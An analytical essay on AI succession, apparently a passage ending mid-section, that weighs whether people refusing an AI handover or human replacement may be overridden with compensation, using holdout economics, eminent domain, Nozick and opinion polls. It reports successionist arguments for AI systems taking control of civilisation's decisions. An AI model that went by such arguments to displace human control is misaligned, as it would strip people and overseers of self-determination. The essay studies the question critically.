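# Overriding dissent to AI succession: holdouts, compensation and eminent domain

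## What AI succession is and why one person's refusal matters

AI succession is the passing of the world from humanity to AI systems. It could take two forms. In one, called a handover or handoff, people go on living, but AI systems make the decisions that determine civilisation's future. In the other, humanity dies out and AI systems carry on without it. A successionist is someone who thinks either form would be good or acceptable, at least under some conditions. Successionists are a small minority. Even a handover is extremely unpopular with the public (Williams, 2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*).

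What people lose in a handover to AI is harder to pin down than what they lose if humankind ends, since they might still be healthy, rich and free to spend their days as they like. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which a person or group can have at one level and lack at another. After a handover, someone might still choose whom to marry and where to live, and get what they chose. But even all humans together could not set a goal for the world as a whole and expect to reach it. For example, they could take back the courts only if the AI systems agreed.

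Some people in the AI industry already see a handover to AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that he saw no other option for humanity once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) exists. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone might die. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes handover from extinction because most people who favour handover are trying to avoid extinction.

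Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group, who reject replacement by AI but want humans to become something else by merging with machines or by uploading. Uploading means copying the structure of a person's brain to run their mind on a computer. Whether it counts as AI succession depends on whether the uploaded minds are still the same people.

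### Who defends it, and who objects

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the best-known advocate of the version in which humankind may end. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far above them that they would want it to take their place. In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York, which the journalist Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He argued there that nothing anywhere may be as rare or as precious as consciousness, the ability to have experiences and to matter morally. Humanity carries it for now, but if AI can carry it much further, and have experiences better than any that humans could imagine, he thinks people should let it. The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, three of the leading AI companies. A researcher from one of the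 major companies told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", as if a preference for humans over digital minds were a prejudice like any other. The cosmologist Martin Rees said in an interview for Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, that humans should step aside if the machines are conscious. That condition matters because a universe full of AI systems that feel nothing would contain none of the bliss that Faggella wants to spread.

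The most careful recent case for AI succession is for a handover of decisions that leaves humans alive. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and quick enough for a period when hard decisions arrive faster than humans can make them. Bentham's Bulldog, whom Forethought identifies as Matthew Adelstein, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay argues that people should hand over only to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. People should first have strong evidence that these AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, and have done well with smaller decisions such as running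 a company.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a future guided by the correct moral values, one guided by a compromise among reasonable values, and one that nobody steers by any values in particular. Bentham's Bulldog expects the third if humans keep control, and guesses that it would have less than 10% of the value of the second, which would itself have less than 10% of the value of the first. On those guesses, the human-run future would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. Most of the difference lies in the lives of digital minds. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more of them than of humans, with a warning not to take the number literally. Even on a far more cautious estimate, a handover would benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

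These numbers are guesses, and their author presents them as such. Any case for overriding people will have to rest on numbers like these.

Opponents dispute both the size of the gain and the right to pursue it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, does both in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that nobody yet understands consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy, and that the loss might be irreversible. An AI could also be good at persuading people of its moral worth without having made any progress in moral philosophy. He allows that some wiser future humanity might choose a handover, but he rejects the idea that the successions likely to happen by default are good ones. Because most people want their children to inherit the future, he says, the main ways to bring succession about are "force or trickery", and neither makes it right. He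 also notes that successionists seldom address whether replacement should go ahead if living people do not agree to it. Nina Panickssery, in *why i am not a successionist*, would prefer a future of human descendants even if it contained less objective value, so a higher estimate of the gain would not answer her objection.

### The dispute of November 2026

By November 2026, leaders of the big AI companies were publicly taking sides on handover. On 25 November, the news outlet Axios reported on their dispute and on opinion inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to that report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving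 cars. They think that once AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, refusing to hand over becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

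Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had already written that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Five days after the report, he and his colleague Greg Brockman set out that position at length in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that Amodei has often spoken for human control. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI, and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that his reply depended on a distinction between letting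 AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial.

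Whoever is right about Anthropic, the dispute was about handover. None of the executives defended the end of humankind, and none defended government by AI under his own name. If Amodei means what he wrote, he will not trade self-determination for better results, however good, so he has already rejected the kind of bargain that is central to the rest of this subject.

### One refusal

A dissenter is a living person who refuses consent to AI succession, for whatever reason. Most refusals bind only the person who makes them. Someone who will not buy a car, for example, does not stop the neighbours from driving. But AI succession cannot easily exempt anyone. If humankind ends, the dissenter ends with it, and if AI systems govern the world, they govern the dissenter's part of it too. A dissenter is therefore like a landowner in the path of a railway, whose refusal to sell a single plot can stop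 the whole line.

If every living person must agree to AI succession, one person can block a gain that successionists call vast. That looks absurd to anyone who believes in the gain. But if unanimity is not required, overriding the person who refused needs a justification, and it is not obvious what that would be.

A vote for AI succession differs from a vote for a tax because there may be no later vote in which humans can reverse it. Nobody thinks that everyone who opposes a tax is owed a veto, but opponents can campaign to repeal it. If succession ends humankind, there will be no later vote. If humans instead hand over control, whether they can reverse the decision depends on the terms. The Forethought podcast with Adelstein discusses whether humans should be able to take control back or should "tie ourselves to the mast". Successionists would also lose the vote if the public dislikes handover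 as much as Williams reports.

Another response is that succession will simply happen, without anyone deciding on it or overriding a dissenter. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will come to run society, and rejects it. He said in a lecture at Harvard that the consensus exists because people think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Bentham's Bulldog, who also expects AI to take over most decisions in the long run, gives a good reason to doubt that no one would decide. Even a gradual handover contains particular acts, such as giving AIs control of the legal system, which somebody has to perform and a dissenter can object to.

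Bentham's Bulldog also answers the dissenter directly, arguing that the stakes outweigh the complaint. On this view, taking away one person's vote would have been worth it to prevent a war that wiped out a continent, and the benefit here is larger still. The argument doesn't depend on compensating the dissenter, or on the essay's suggested compromise, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens to the rest of the universe.

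Many people will find that too quick. They may accept that a large enough benefit can justify harming someone and still think that person has been wronged, or at least has a claim on those who gained. Compensation is supposed to meet that claim.

### The compensation argument

The argument joins separate literatures. Successionists supply the estimate of the gain, and property law and welfare economics supply the idea that payment can settle the matter. It has four premises:

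1. The gain from AI succession is very large.
2. The dissenter's loss is finite, so that some payment would make up for it.
3. The gain can pay for the loss and leave something over.
4. A loss that someone has paid for in full is no wrong to the person who bore it.

If all four hold, those who bring about AI succession may override the dissenter as long as they pay full compensation, and the dissenter then has no remaining complaint. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off, by their own preferences, than if the act had not been done. A sum that a court or an AI thinks generous may fall well short of that.

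One dissenter is the easiest case for the successionist, because there is only one person to pay. If there were ten, and each would willingly give up their objection for $50 million, paying them all would cost $500 million, which is trivial if premise 1 is anywhere near right. The $50 million is each person's reservation price, the least they would willingly accept. But if an eleventh person would not agree at any price, no amount of money would get everyone's agreement. A gain a thousand times bigger would not change that, so the enormous figures in the successionist literature support premise 1 but not premise 2.

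Premise 1 is open to the doubts already raised about whether AI systems would be conscious and whether anyone can tell a good successor from a persuasive one. The concepts from law and economics concern what the gain would justify if it were real, and do not test whether it is.

Whether premise 2 holds depends first on why the dissenter refuses. A holdout would accept some feasible price but wants more, so their loss is finite by definition. A sincere objector refuses because no feasible offer would leave them as well off in their own judgment. Death makes the premise harder to defend, since a payment is worth little to someone who will not be alive to receive it. The end of humankind adds a different difficulty, because some people care about what happens after they are gone, and money spent on them does not address that concern.

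Successionists count the gain in premise 3 mostly as the welfare of digital minds, but the dissenter needs compensation that a human can use. This could be a guaranteed life of great wealth, at least if humans survive, or uploading, which would give the dissenter continued life in place of the life taken. The winners might also be able to compensate the dissenter but never do so. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if its winners could fully compensate its losers and still gain, even if they don't. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the winners never compensate the dissenter, AI succession might still be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, and premise 4 would not apply.

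Premise 4 is the argument's main moral claim. Lawyers distinguish a property rule, under which others can take a right only with its holder's consent, from a liability rule, under which they can take it without consent if they pay a price set by someone else. Premise 4 applies a liability rule to the dissenter's stake in the human future. The most familiar liability rule is eminent domain, a state's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Many societies accept these forced sales of land. Eminent domain differs from AI succession, however, because the landowner is still alive to receive the money and can buy another house.

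## Holdouts and sincere objectors

The usual reason for forcing sales of land is the holdout problem. It arises in land assembly, when a builder needs many neighbouring plots for one project and any owner can stop the project by refusing to sell.

Suppose a developer wants 100 parcels, each worth 1 to its owner. Together they would be worth 300 to the developer, but if one is missing, the other 99 are worth no more than before. A complete sale therefore creates a surplus of 200. If the developer paid each owner 2, every owner would gain 1 and the developer would gain 100.

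An owner gains by selling last. If the developer has bought 99 parcels at 2 each, and they are worth 99 without the final parcel and 300 with it, the developer would pay up to 201 for a parcel its owner values at 1. If the two split the difference, the owner gets 101, about fifty times what each neighbour got. Every owner can work this out, and if they all wait to be last, nobody sells. The developer can also work out that paying the last owner the full 201 would mean a loss of 99 on the whole project, so a cautious developer may never start.

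Contracts that take effect only if everyone signs would protect the developer from being stuck with 99 useless parcels, but they would also let any owner block the sale. The developer can afford an average of 3 per parcel, so if each owner asks for 4, the sale fails even though it would have created a surplus of 200. None of these owners objects to the project. A forced sale at 2 would leave each of them better off than no sale, which is why overriding a holdout can look harmless.

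### Agreement among billions

Unanimity also fails when nobody is bargaining. If each of 100 owners independently agrees with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 owners, it is about 0.004%.

AI succession, in either form, would need the agreement of about 8 billion people. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, about eight refusals would be expected, and the chance of none would be about 0.03%. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

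People take their opinions from families, churches and political parties, so their refusals are not independent. This makes complete agreement somewhat more likely than in the arithmetic above, but it also means that any refusals will come in large groups. Either way, a rule that required everyone's consent would almost certainly forbid AI succession, along with nearly everything else that affects everyone. Successionists are therefore right that a failure to reach unanimity is little evidence about whether a project is good. It is also little evidence about why people refused, since the eight could be holding out for a planet each or could be people who would refuse any offer.

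### Owners who would not sell

Macy's department store in New York fills most of a block but is built around a small building at the corner of Broadway and 34th Street. For 60 years that building carried a sign in the shape of a Macy's shopping bag. Whatever else its owners felt about the corner, they were willing to sell it for enough money, and in 1911 it sold for $1 million, an unprecedented sum at the time.

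A mile north, the builders of Rockefeller Center met two refusals on the same stretch of Sixth Avenue. John F. Maxwell would not sell his property at all. Daniel Hurley and Patrick Daly, who ran a speakeasy on a long lease, reportedly said they would leave for $250 million. The tower has setbacks at both corners. Maxwell looks like a sincere objector, but Hurley and Daly are harder to classify because such a high price might have been an opening bid or a rude refusal.

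Edith Macefield is a clearer case. In 2006 she turned down $750,000 for her house in Seattle, and then $1 million plus help finding a similar home and free home care for the rest of her life. She had nothing against the development, but she was in her eighties and found moving too hard. The press still made her a folk hero of resistance to developers. The builders put up five-storey walls on three sides of her house, and she died there in 2008.

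Chinese developers call the homes of owners who refuse to leave "nail houses", because they stick out like nails that nobody can pull out or hammer down. In Chongqing, Wu Ping and her husband Yang Wu held out for two years on a site they had shared with some 280 other households, which was to become a shopping mall. The developers cut off their power and water and dug a pit around the house. The couple refused 3.5 million yuan, about $453,000, and settled in 2007. In Wenling, an elderly couple refused the government's price from 2001 until December 2012, when they accepted about $41,000. By then, a two-lane road ran past both sides of their house.

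The Chinese owners accepted an offer in the end, but that does not show they were holdouts. By then their house stood in the middle of a road, which made it a much worse place to live than the house they had refused to sell. They accepted the offer for the spoiled house, and may have wanted far more for the original one or been unwilling to sell it at any price.

### Telling them apart

The obvious test is whether the person has a price, but it is conclusive only when they freely accept an offer, which shows that they had one. A refusal shows only that this offer was too low or that they expect a better one. Macefield might have moved for $20 million, but nobody offered that much.

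The owner of the last parcel would gain by hiding the price they would accept. Their best bluff is to say that the parcel is not for sale at any price, which is also what a sincere objector says, so a government can't tell the two apart by listening to them. Promising to spare sincere objectors would lead every holdout to claim to be one, while treating every refusal as a bluff would force people like Macefield out of their homes.

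The most revealing test of sincerity comes when a developer can build without the refuser's plot, and so can make a credible final offer. Someone bluffing for more money should accept it, because no better offer will come. Macefield refused hers and stayed, which is better evidence of her sincerity than any public statement she could have made.

Self-assessed valuation is meant to reveal an owner's price without bargaining. All owners declare what their property is worth, pay a yearly tax on that figure, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Declaring a higher value raises the tax, while declaring a lower one risks a sale at a low price. The incentive to declare truthfully is exactly right only when the tax rate equals the chance that someone will buy at the owner's true value. With a 5% tax and a 5% chance of a sale, raising the declaration by 1 adds 0.05 in tax and an average of 0.05 in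 sale proceeds, so owners gain nothing by exaggerating. But suppose an owner values a parcel at 1 and knows that a developer needs this last parcel and will pay up to 201. Declaring 200 then costs 10 in tax and almost certainly leads to a sale at 199 more than the parcel is worth to the owner. To prevent this, owners must declare values before anyone announces a project.

If governments taxed people in this way on the declared value of their stake in the human future, the scheme would expose some holdouts, because a person willing to give up that stake for a modest sum would declare a modest sum to save tax. But it would not measure what a sincere objector stands to lose. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and spends all of it on a 2% tax can declare at most $2 million, even if it would take much more to compensate them, while a billionaire who cared much less could declare a much larger sum.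 Someone who would refuse any sum could not declare an accurate figure.

### What the tests say about dissenters

Nobody has yet offered to buy anyone's consent to AI succession, so those who refuse in print today cannot be holding out for a better offer. That could change once someone has money to hand out. Governments seem more likely than individuals to hold out, since they can negotiate. A government might demand a larger share of the gains while many of its citizens object sincerely.

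Some dissenters would accept AI succession under certain conditions, but not in exchange for money. Nina Panickssery would choose human descendants over a better AI, yet she grants in *why i am not a successionist* that trying to build a worthy AI successor would make sense if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Her answer depends on whether humanity is doomed anyway, and paying her would not change that.

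Bypassing the holdout, the test of sincerity that worked best on landowners, is mostly unavailable here unless humans and AIs divide up space between them. A dissenter who cannot be bypassed cannot prove their sincerity as Macefield did. Anyone who did have a price would also have enormous leverage, so successionists could reasonably suspect that some of the refusals they met were bluffs.

### How many people object

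An anonymous survey avoids part of this difficulty, because respondents cannot raise their price by saying no to a pollster. Surveys also provide evidence about whether the dissenter is alone. The pollsters below asked about related questions, but none asked directly whether AI should replace humanity. Nearly all of their evidence comes from the United States.

The most useful figures are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults from late September and early October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published it. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then rated possible reasons for not developing it. Two of those reasons come close to the two forms of AI succession. 66% said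 the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, and 65% said the same of the replacement of human decision-making.

Another 23% called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may be unconcerned about extinction or think it too unlikely to matter. Others may have misunderstood the question, which asked how good a reason was for not doing something.

When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% of respondents gave answers that the pollsters labelled "not bought in". That group includes the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it, but also people who would go ahead once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 16% wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The 30% come closest to refusing outright, but they rejected the technology, which is different from rejecting AI succession. A person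 could welcome a superhuman AI that cures diseases under human control and still be horrified by a handover. Someone else might oppose building it only because the companies seem careless.

The poll question that comes closest to asking about replacement is in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,004 likely US voters that February. Offered two visions of AI, 80% chose the one in which AI "serves people, and does not replace them", and 10% chose the other. But the popular option also promised privacy rights, protection for children, limits on concentrated power and legal liability for companies, while the alternative offered fast progress with light rules and did not mention replacing anyone. A parent who cared only about protecting children would have picked the first option, so the result does not show how many voters oppose succession.

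Poll questions about control are easier to interpret. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that about eight in ten of 2,140 US adults polled in September 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Taken literally, an off switch requirement rules out any handover that humans could not reverse, but still allows a reversible one.

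Americans have reservations about AI but do not reject it outright. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but that people are far less comfortable once AI makes decisions about them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* surveyed 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 about "AI dominating humans" and found that 41% were very or extremely concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned at all. Those who were not concerned might not mind a handover, or might not expect one.

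Small changes in wording shift all such numbers. In *My hobby running deranged surveys*, an amateur pollster reports that only 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 75% thought it was a bad one. When the question was about AI that recursively improves itself, which would probably lead to superintelligence, support doubled to 12%. The pollster also asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation, and only 39% said yes. If so many people hesitate over a tenfold rise in income, nobody should rely on a survey that asks what price they would accept for the human future.

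The polls also don't show how strongly people feel. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. People may rank an issue low because they feel powerless over it. Speaking to Ortutay and Sanders about AI, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A successionist who concluded from the low ranking that these objections would be cheap to buy off could therefore be mistaken.

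Even with these doubts, the polls make a lone dissenter very implausible. If even a tenth of the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI also refused AI succession, the United States alone would have about 8 million adult dissenters.

### When refusal is common

In the land example, a forced sale is attractive because everyone knows there is a surplus. Now suppose that nobody is bluffing and some owners really do value their parcels at 10. With one such owner, the parcels are worth 109 to their current owners, and the sale is still worth making. With 23, they are worth 307, and the developer could not pay all the owners what their land is worth to them out of the 300 it would bring. This sale also fails, but it should, because forcing it through would destroy value.

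Successionists can reply that their gain is far more than 300. If all of the 30% refused, compensating those people, about 80 million American adults, at $50 million each would cost $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the world produces in a year. That is still small to someone counting the welfare of digital minds across galaxies. So common refusal does not by itself prove that there is no surplus, but it makes the result depend entirely on the estimate of the gain and on the assumption that all 80 million have a price, when some of them surely do not.

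Widespread refusal is also some evidence that the estimate is wrong. If one owner in a hundred turns down a generous offer, the reason is probably peculiar to that owner, but if most do, the buyer may have misjudged what the land is for. Ignorance about AI doesn't easily explain the refusals. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do, and 79% of the high scorers called potential extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, against 48% of the low scorers. However, respondents who worked in AI or machine learning seemed more favorable to building it, with 52% supporting unrestricted development.

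The complaint against a holdout also weakens when most owners refuse to sell. A holdout has power only because everyone else has agreed, and the 99 neighbours can fairly say that one person is trying to take a gain that needed all of them. When most owners refuse, the few who want to sell are disappointed, but there is no agreement for anyone to exploit.

Successionists might reply that the real majority has not been born. A railway's future passengers take no part in the negotiations either, and governments override landowners partly for their sake. This is a serious reply, but it gives up the comparison with a holdout, who is one person blocking what everybody else wants. The case for override would instead be that a small minority may act on behalf of beings who do not yet exist, against the wishes of a great many living people.

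## Whether payment can replace consent

A successionist who grants that millions of people would refuse can still rely on premise 4 of the compensation argument, that imposing a loss on someone doesn't wrong them if they are fully compensated. Payment can replace consent if rights exist only to protect people from loss, but not if rights also let people decide what happens to them.

### Property rules and liability rules

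*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates two decisions that every legal system has to make: who has a right, for example whether a factory may make smoke or its neighbours may have clean air, and how to protect that right. Under a property rule the holder sets the price, and under a liability rule a court or other public body does. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if both sides want it.

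One house can have all these protections at once. A neighbour who wants it must buy it, a government that wants it for a road can force a sale, and a court can cancel a sale that the owner agreed to while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for liability rules is the holdout problem. In their example, a park would be worth $10 million to a town's 100,000 citizens, and the 1,000 owners of the land value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all. Holdouts among the owners can block the sale, and citizens can also prevent it by pretending not to want the park in the hope that others will pay. A government can avoid both problems by setting the price of the land and taxing the citizens. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that an owner who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him may be telling the truth, but officials will still pay him the standard value because they have no good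 way to check.

Accepting the compensation argument would change a person's say over AI succession in a similar way. At present, paying compensation does not make it legal to kill someone, and in most countries the victim's consent does not either. Nobody may buy or sell a vote. Succession that ends humankind would take people's lives, and a handover to AI would take away most of what their votes are for. Under the compensation argument, a liability rule would cover both lives and votes. A court, or perhaps the AI systems themselves, would set a price, and once someone had paid it, a person's refusal would no longer count.

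Calabresi and Melamed justify liability rules by the difficulty of bargaining, and their reasoning seems to apply here, since bargaining with 8 billion people would be far harder than bargaining with 1,000 landowners. However, it covers only transfers that the other side would accept at some feasible price. Bargaining has failed when a holdout blocks a handover, but it has worked when a sincere objector does, because both sides have learned that no deal is possible.

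Calabresi and Melamed also discuss why the law does not just charge a thief the value of what he stole. One reason is that a court can only estimate that value, so the thief's willingness to pay it doesn't show that the thing is worth more to him than to its owner. Another is that the thief could have made the owner an offer, because he knows what he will take and from whom, whereas a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit. They think criminal penalties exist partly to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them. Like the thief, successionists know what they would take and from whom, since the future they want to give away belongs to everyone alive.

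Some later writers look more favorably on forced sales. *Optional Law in Property* recounts their argument that liability rules can be better even when bargaining costs are low, and the reply from scholars of property law that property rules should be the default. That dispute is about efficiency. Even if liability rules proved more efficient, because forced sales would often move things to the people who value them most, the seller might still have a complaint.

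An inalienability rule, which forbids a sale even when the owner is willing, would protect the human future more strictly than most dissenters ask. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that people may want to stop others from selling their freedom from pollution, partly because later generations could inherit damage they cannot reverse. The same reasoning would rule out irreversible AI succession even if every living person had named a price and been paid.

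### Who keeps the surplus

The philosopher Robert Nozick is best known for arguing that the state should do little more than protect people's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a boundary around each person, which others cross when they do something to that person that requires consent. In chapter 4 he asks why anyone should forbid such crossings if the person who crosses always pays compensation. For Nozick, as in the compensation argument, full compensation is payment that leaves the person whose boundary was crossed no worse off.

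Nozick adds that the victim must take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If someone refuses to make sensible changes that would help them get over a loss, the taker owes only what a prudent person would have lost. A dissenter who refused on principle to use anything that AI systems provided after a handover might therefore be paid less than they lost. Nozick leaves open what baseline to use if the victim's life was about to get worse anyway, which would matter a great deal if AI might soon kill everyone.

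Even a payment that meets this definition can be unfair. Suppose that a handover would be worth 1,000 to successionists and that the one dissenter has a reservation price of 10. A deal would then create a surplus of 990. Full compensation gives the dissenter 10 and the successionists the whole surplus. If they had bargained and split the surplus equally, the dissenter would have received 10 + 495 = 505. If the handover were worth 1,000,000, an equal split would give the dissenter 500,005, but full compensation would still be 10. Full compensation therefore gives the dissenter no share of the gains, however large, that successionists cite as the reason to go ahead.

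Nozick objects that a rule of full compensation always gives the taker the best bargain the taker could have struck, and that nobody has offered a reason for this. He does not say that an equal split of the gains is correct, since he thinks nobody has an acceptable theory of the fair price. He calls the price that the two sides would have negotiated "market compensation", and says the best way to discover it is to let them negotiate.

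A successionist can answer this objection by paying generously. If the gain is as large as they believe, they could easily afford to pay 505. The objection therefore supports paying dissenters more, but not giving them a veto.

An equal split also shrinks quickly as the number of dissenters grows. With nine dissenters, each with a veto and a reservation price of 10, the surplus is 1,000 − 90 = 910. The nine and the successionists each get an equal share of 91, so every dissenter receives 101 in total. With 100 dissenters, the reservation prices add up to 1,000, leaving no surplus. In the land example, the owner of the last parcel got 101 by splitting the difference with the developer, but only because 99 neighbours had already sold for 2. That would be a fair share if only two people had to agree, but it is a holdout's demand when a hundred do.

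Successionists might try to use Nozick's own exception to sharing the surplus. He thinks a blackmailer may charge only what he loses by staying silent, because the victim ends up no better off than if the blackmailer had never existed. For example, an author who has found out a secret may ask for the royalties lost by leaving it out of a book, but not for whatever the subject would pay. Successionists could say the same of a holdout who does not mind a handover and refuses only to get money. On that view, the holdout deserves only 10. But a blackmailer threatens to do something, whereas a dissenter, like someone who refuses to sell a house, only declines to give up what they already have.

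### Fear of acts that someone will pay for

Nozick argues that people would fear some acts even if they were sure to receive full compensation that left them no worse off. He imagines a man who hears that someone broke his arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks that person did rather well. If a stranger then told the man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he would spend the month afraid, and an extra $500 would not calm him. He would probably not worry if the stranger had said the same about borrowing his car. Nozick explains that people fear particular parts of an outcome, such as pain, even when they would welcome the outcome as a whole, including the payment.

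An attacker could compensate the victim for the fear as well as the broken arm. But if a society allowed assault whenever the attacker paid compensation, many people would fear assaults that never came, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. Nozick concludes that assault affects more people than the attacker and victim, and that others may forbid it even if the attacker is certain to pay.

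This argument about fear still applies to the end of humankind, though awkwardly, since everyone would be a victim and no one merely a frightened bystander. If governments announced that AI developers could override anyone who refused, as long as they paid, people would be afraid from that day on, even if succession never happened. The gains meant to fund the payments would arrive only later, if at all. The polls suggest that many people are already worried without any such rule.

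A handover might be more like the borrowed car for people who expect to live as before. Nozick also concedes that fear may not be a deep reason to forbid something. People who grew up among random assaults might learn to tolerate them. Similarly, people who grew up with AI judges and ministers might not fear a handover, so successionists could wait for such a generation.

### What payment leaves out

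Nozick says that a system of crossing boundaries for a price "embodies the use of persons as means". He gives this objection only part of a sentence, but it matters most for premise 4. Successionists could answer the complaint about surplus by paying more, and the fear might eventually pass, but neither would answer this objection.

Suppose a surgeon takes a kidney from a sleeping patient to save a stranger, and leaves $1 million by the bed. The patient wakes up furious, but admits after a week that he would rather have the money than the kidney. He has received more than full compensation. Most people would still say that the surgeon wronged him, because it was his kidney and his decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes the general point that payment may make up for a loss of welfare but does not undo the wrong of using someone.

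A successionist might reply that being ignored is also a loss, and that full compensation has to cover it. If the patient minds that nobody asked him, the surgeon should have left $2 million. Some people do have a price for being ignored, and once paid they may honestly say they have no complaint. But other people would not accept any sum for having their refusal ignored, so the reply defends premise 4 by giving up premise 2, which holds that the loss is finite. No payment can fully compensate these people if the successionist counts that loss, and payment does not answer their objection if the successionist leaves it out.

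Nozick is inconsistent about this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his fourth chapter treats every right as fundamentally a liability-rule claim, which becomes as strong as a property-rule claim when compensation is impossible or too hard to work out. Elsewhere in the book, he treats a right to something as a right to choose what happens to it, with no exception for people who are willing to pay. His starting point, that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others, gives some support to the weaker view, because it is not clear that the others have sacrificed someone they compensate in full.

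The encyclopedia entry also points out a consequence that conflicts with Nozick's strong opposition to paternalism. If rights protect people only from overall loss, they do not protect them from interference for their own good. On this view, AI systems that took over a country against a dissenter's will would not have wronged the dissenter if they left that person healthier and richer by the person's own standards. Anyone who thinks the dissenter would still have a complaint must reject premise 4.

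### When nobody can ask

Nozick doesn't want to forbid every boundary crossing that lacks consent. If the law punished them all, including accidents, people would constantly fear punishment for things they never meant to do. Sometimes nobody can ask the victim, because nobody knows who it will be or how to reach them. Sometimes asking would be far too expensive, as in Nozick's examples of fetching a monk out of a six-month vow of silence and surveying an entire population to find the one person affected. If an act is valuable enough to cover its costs and does not frighten people, he is inclined to allow it if the victim is paid afterwards. But he doesn't arrive at a precise rule, and he sees little use in requiring benefits to be "great enough" unless a society has some way to decide which ones are.

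This could help successionists with people who cannot answer, such as infants, patients in comas and members of isolated tribes. It would not excuse them from asking everyone else. Even at $10 a head, polling 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, which is far less than the gain they expect. The larger they say that gain is, the less the cost of a poll can justify not holding one.

Nozick also excludes dissenters from his exception by requiring, in brackets, that whatever prevents consent be something "other than the victim's refusing to agree". The exception is for people whose answer nobody can get.

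### Storms and large gains

An emergency may justify overriding even a plain refusal. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) describes a hiker caught in a blizzard in the mountains. The hiker breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that the hiker was right to break in but owes the owner for the damage.

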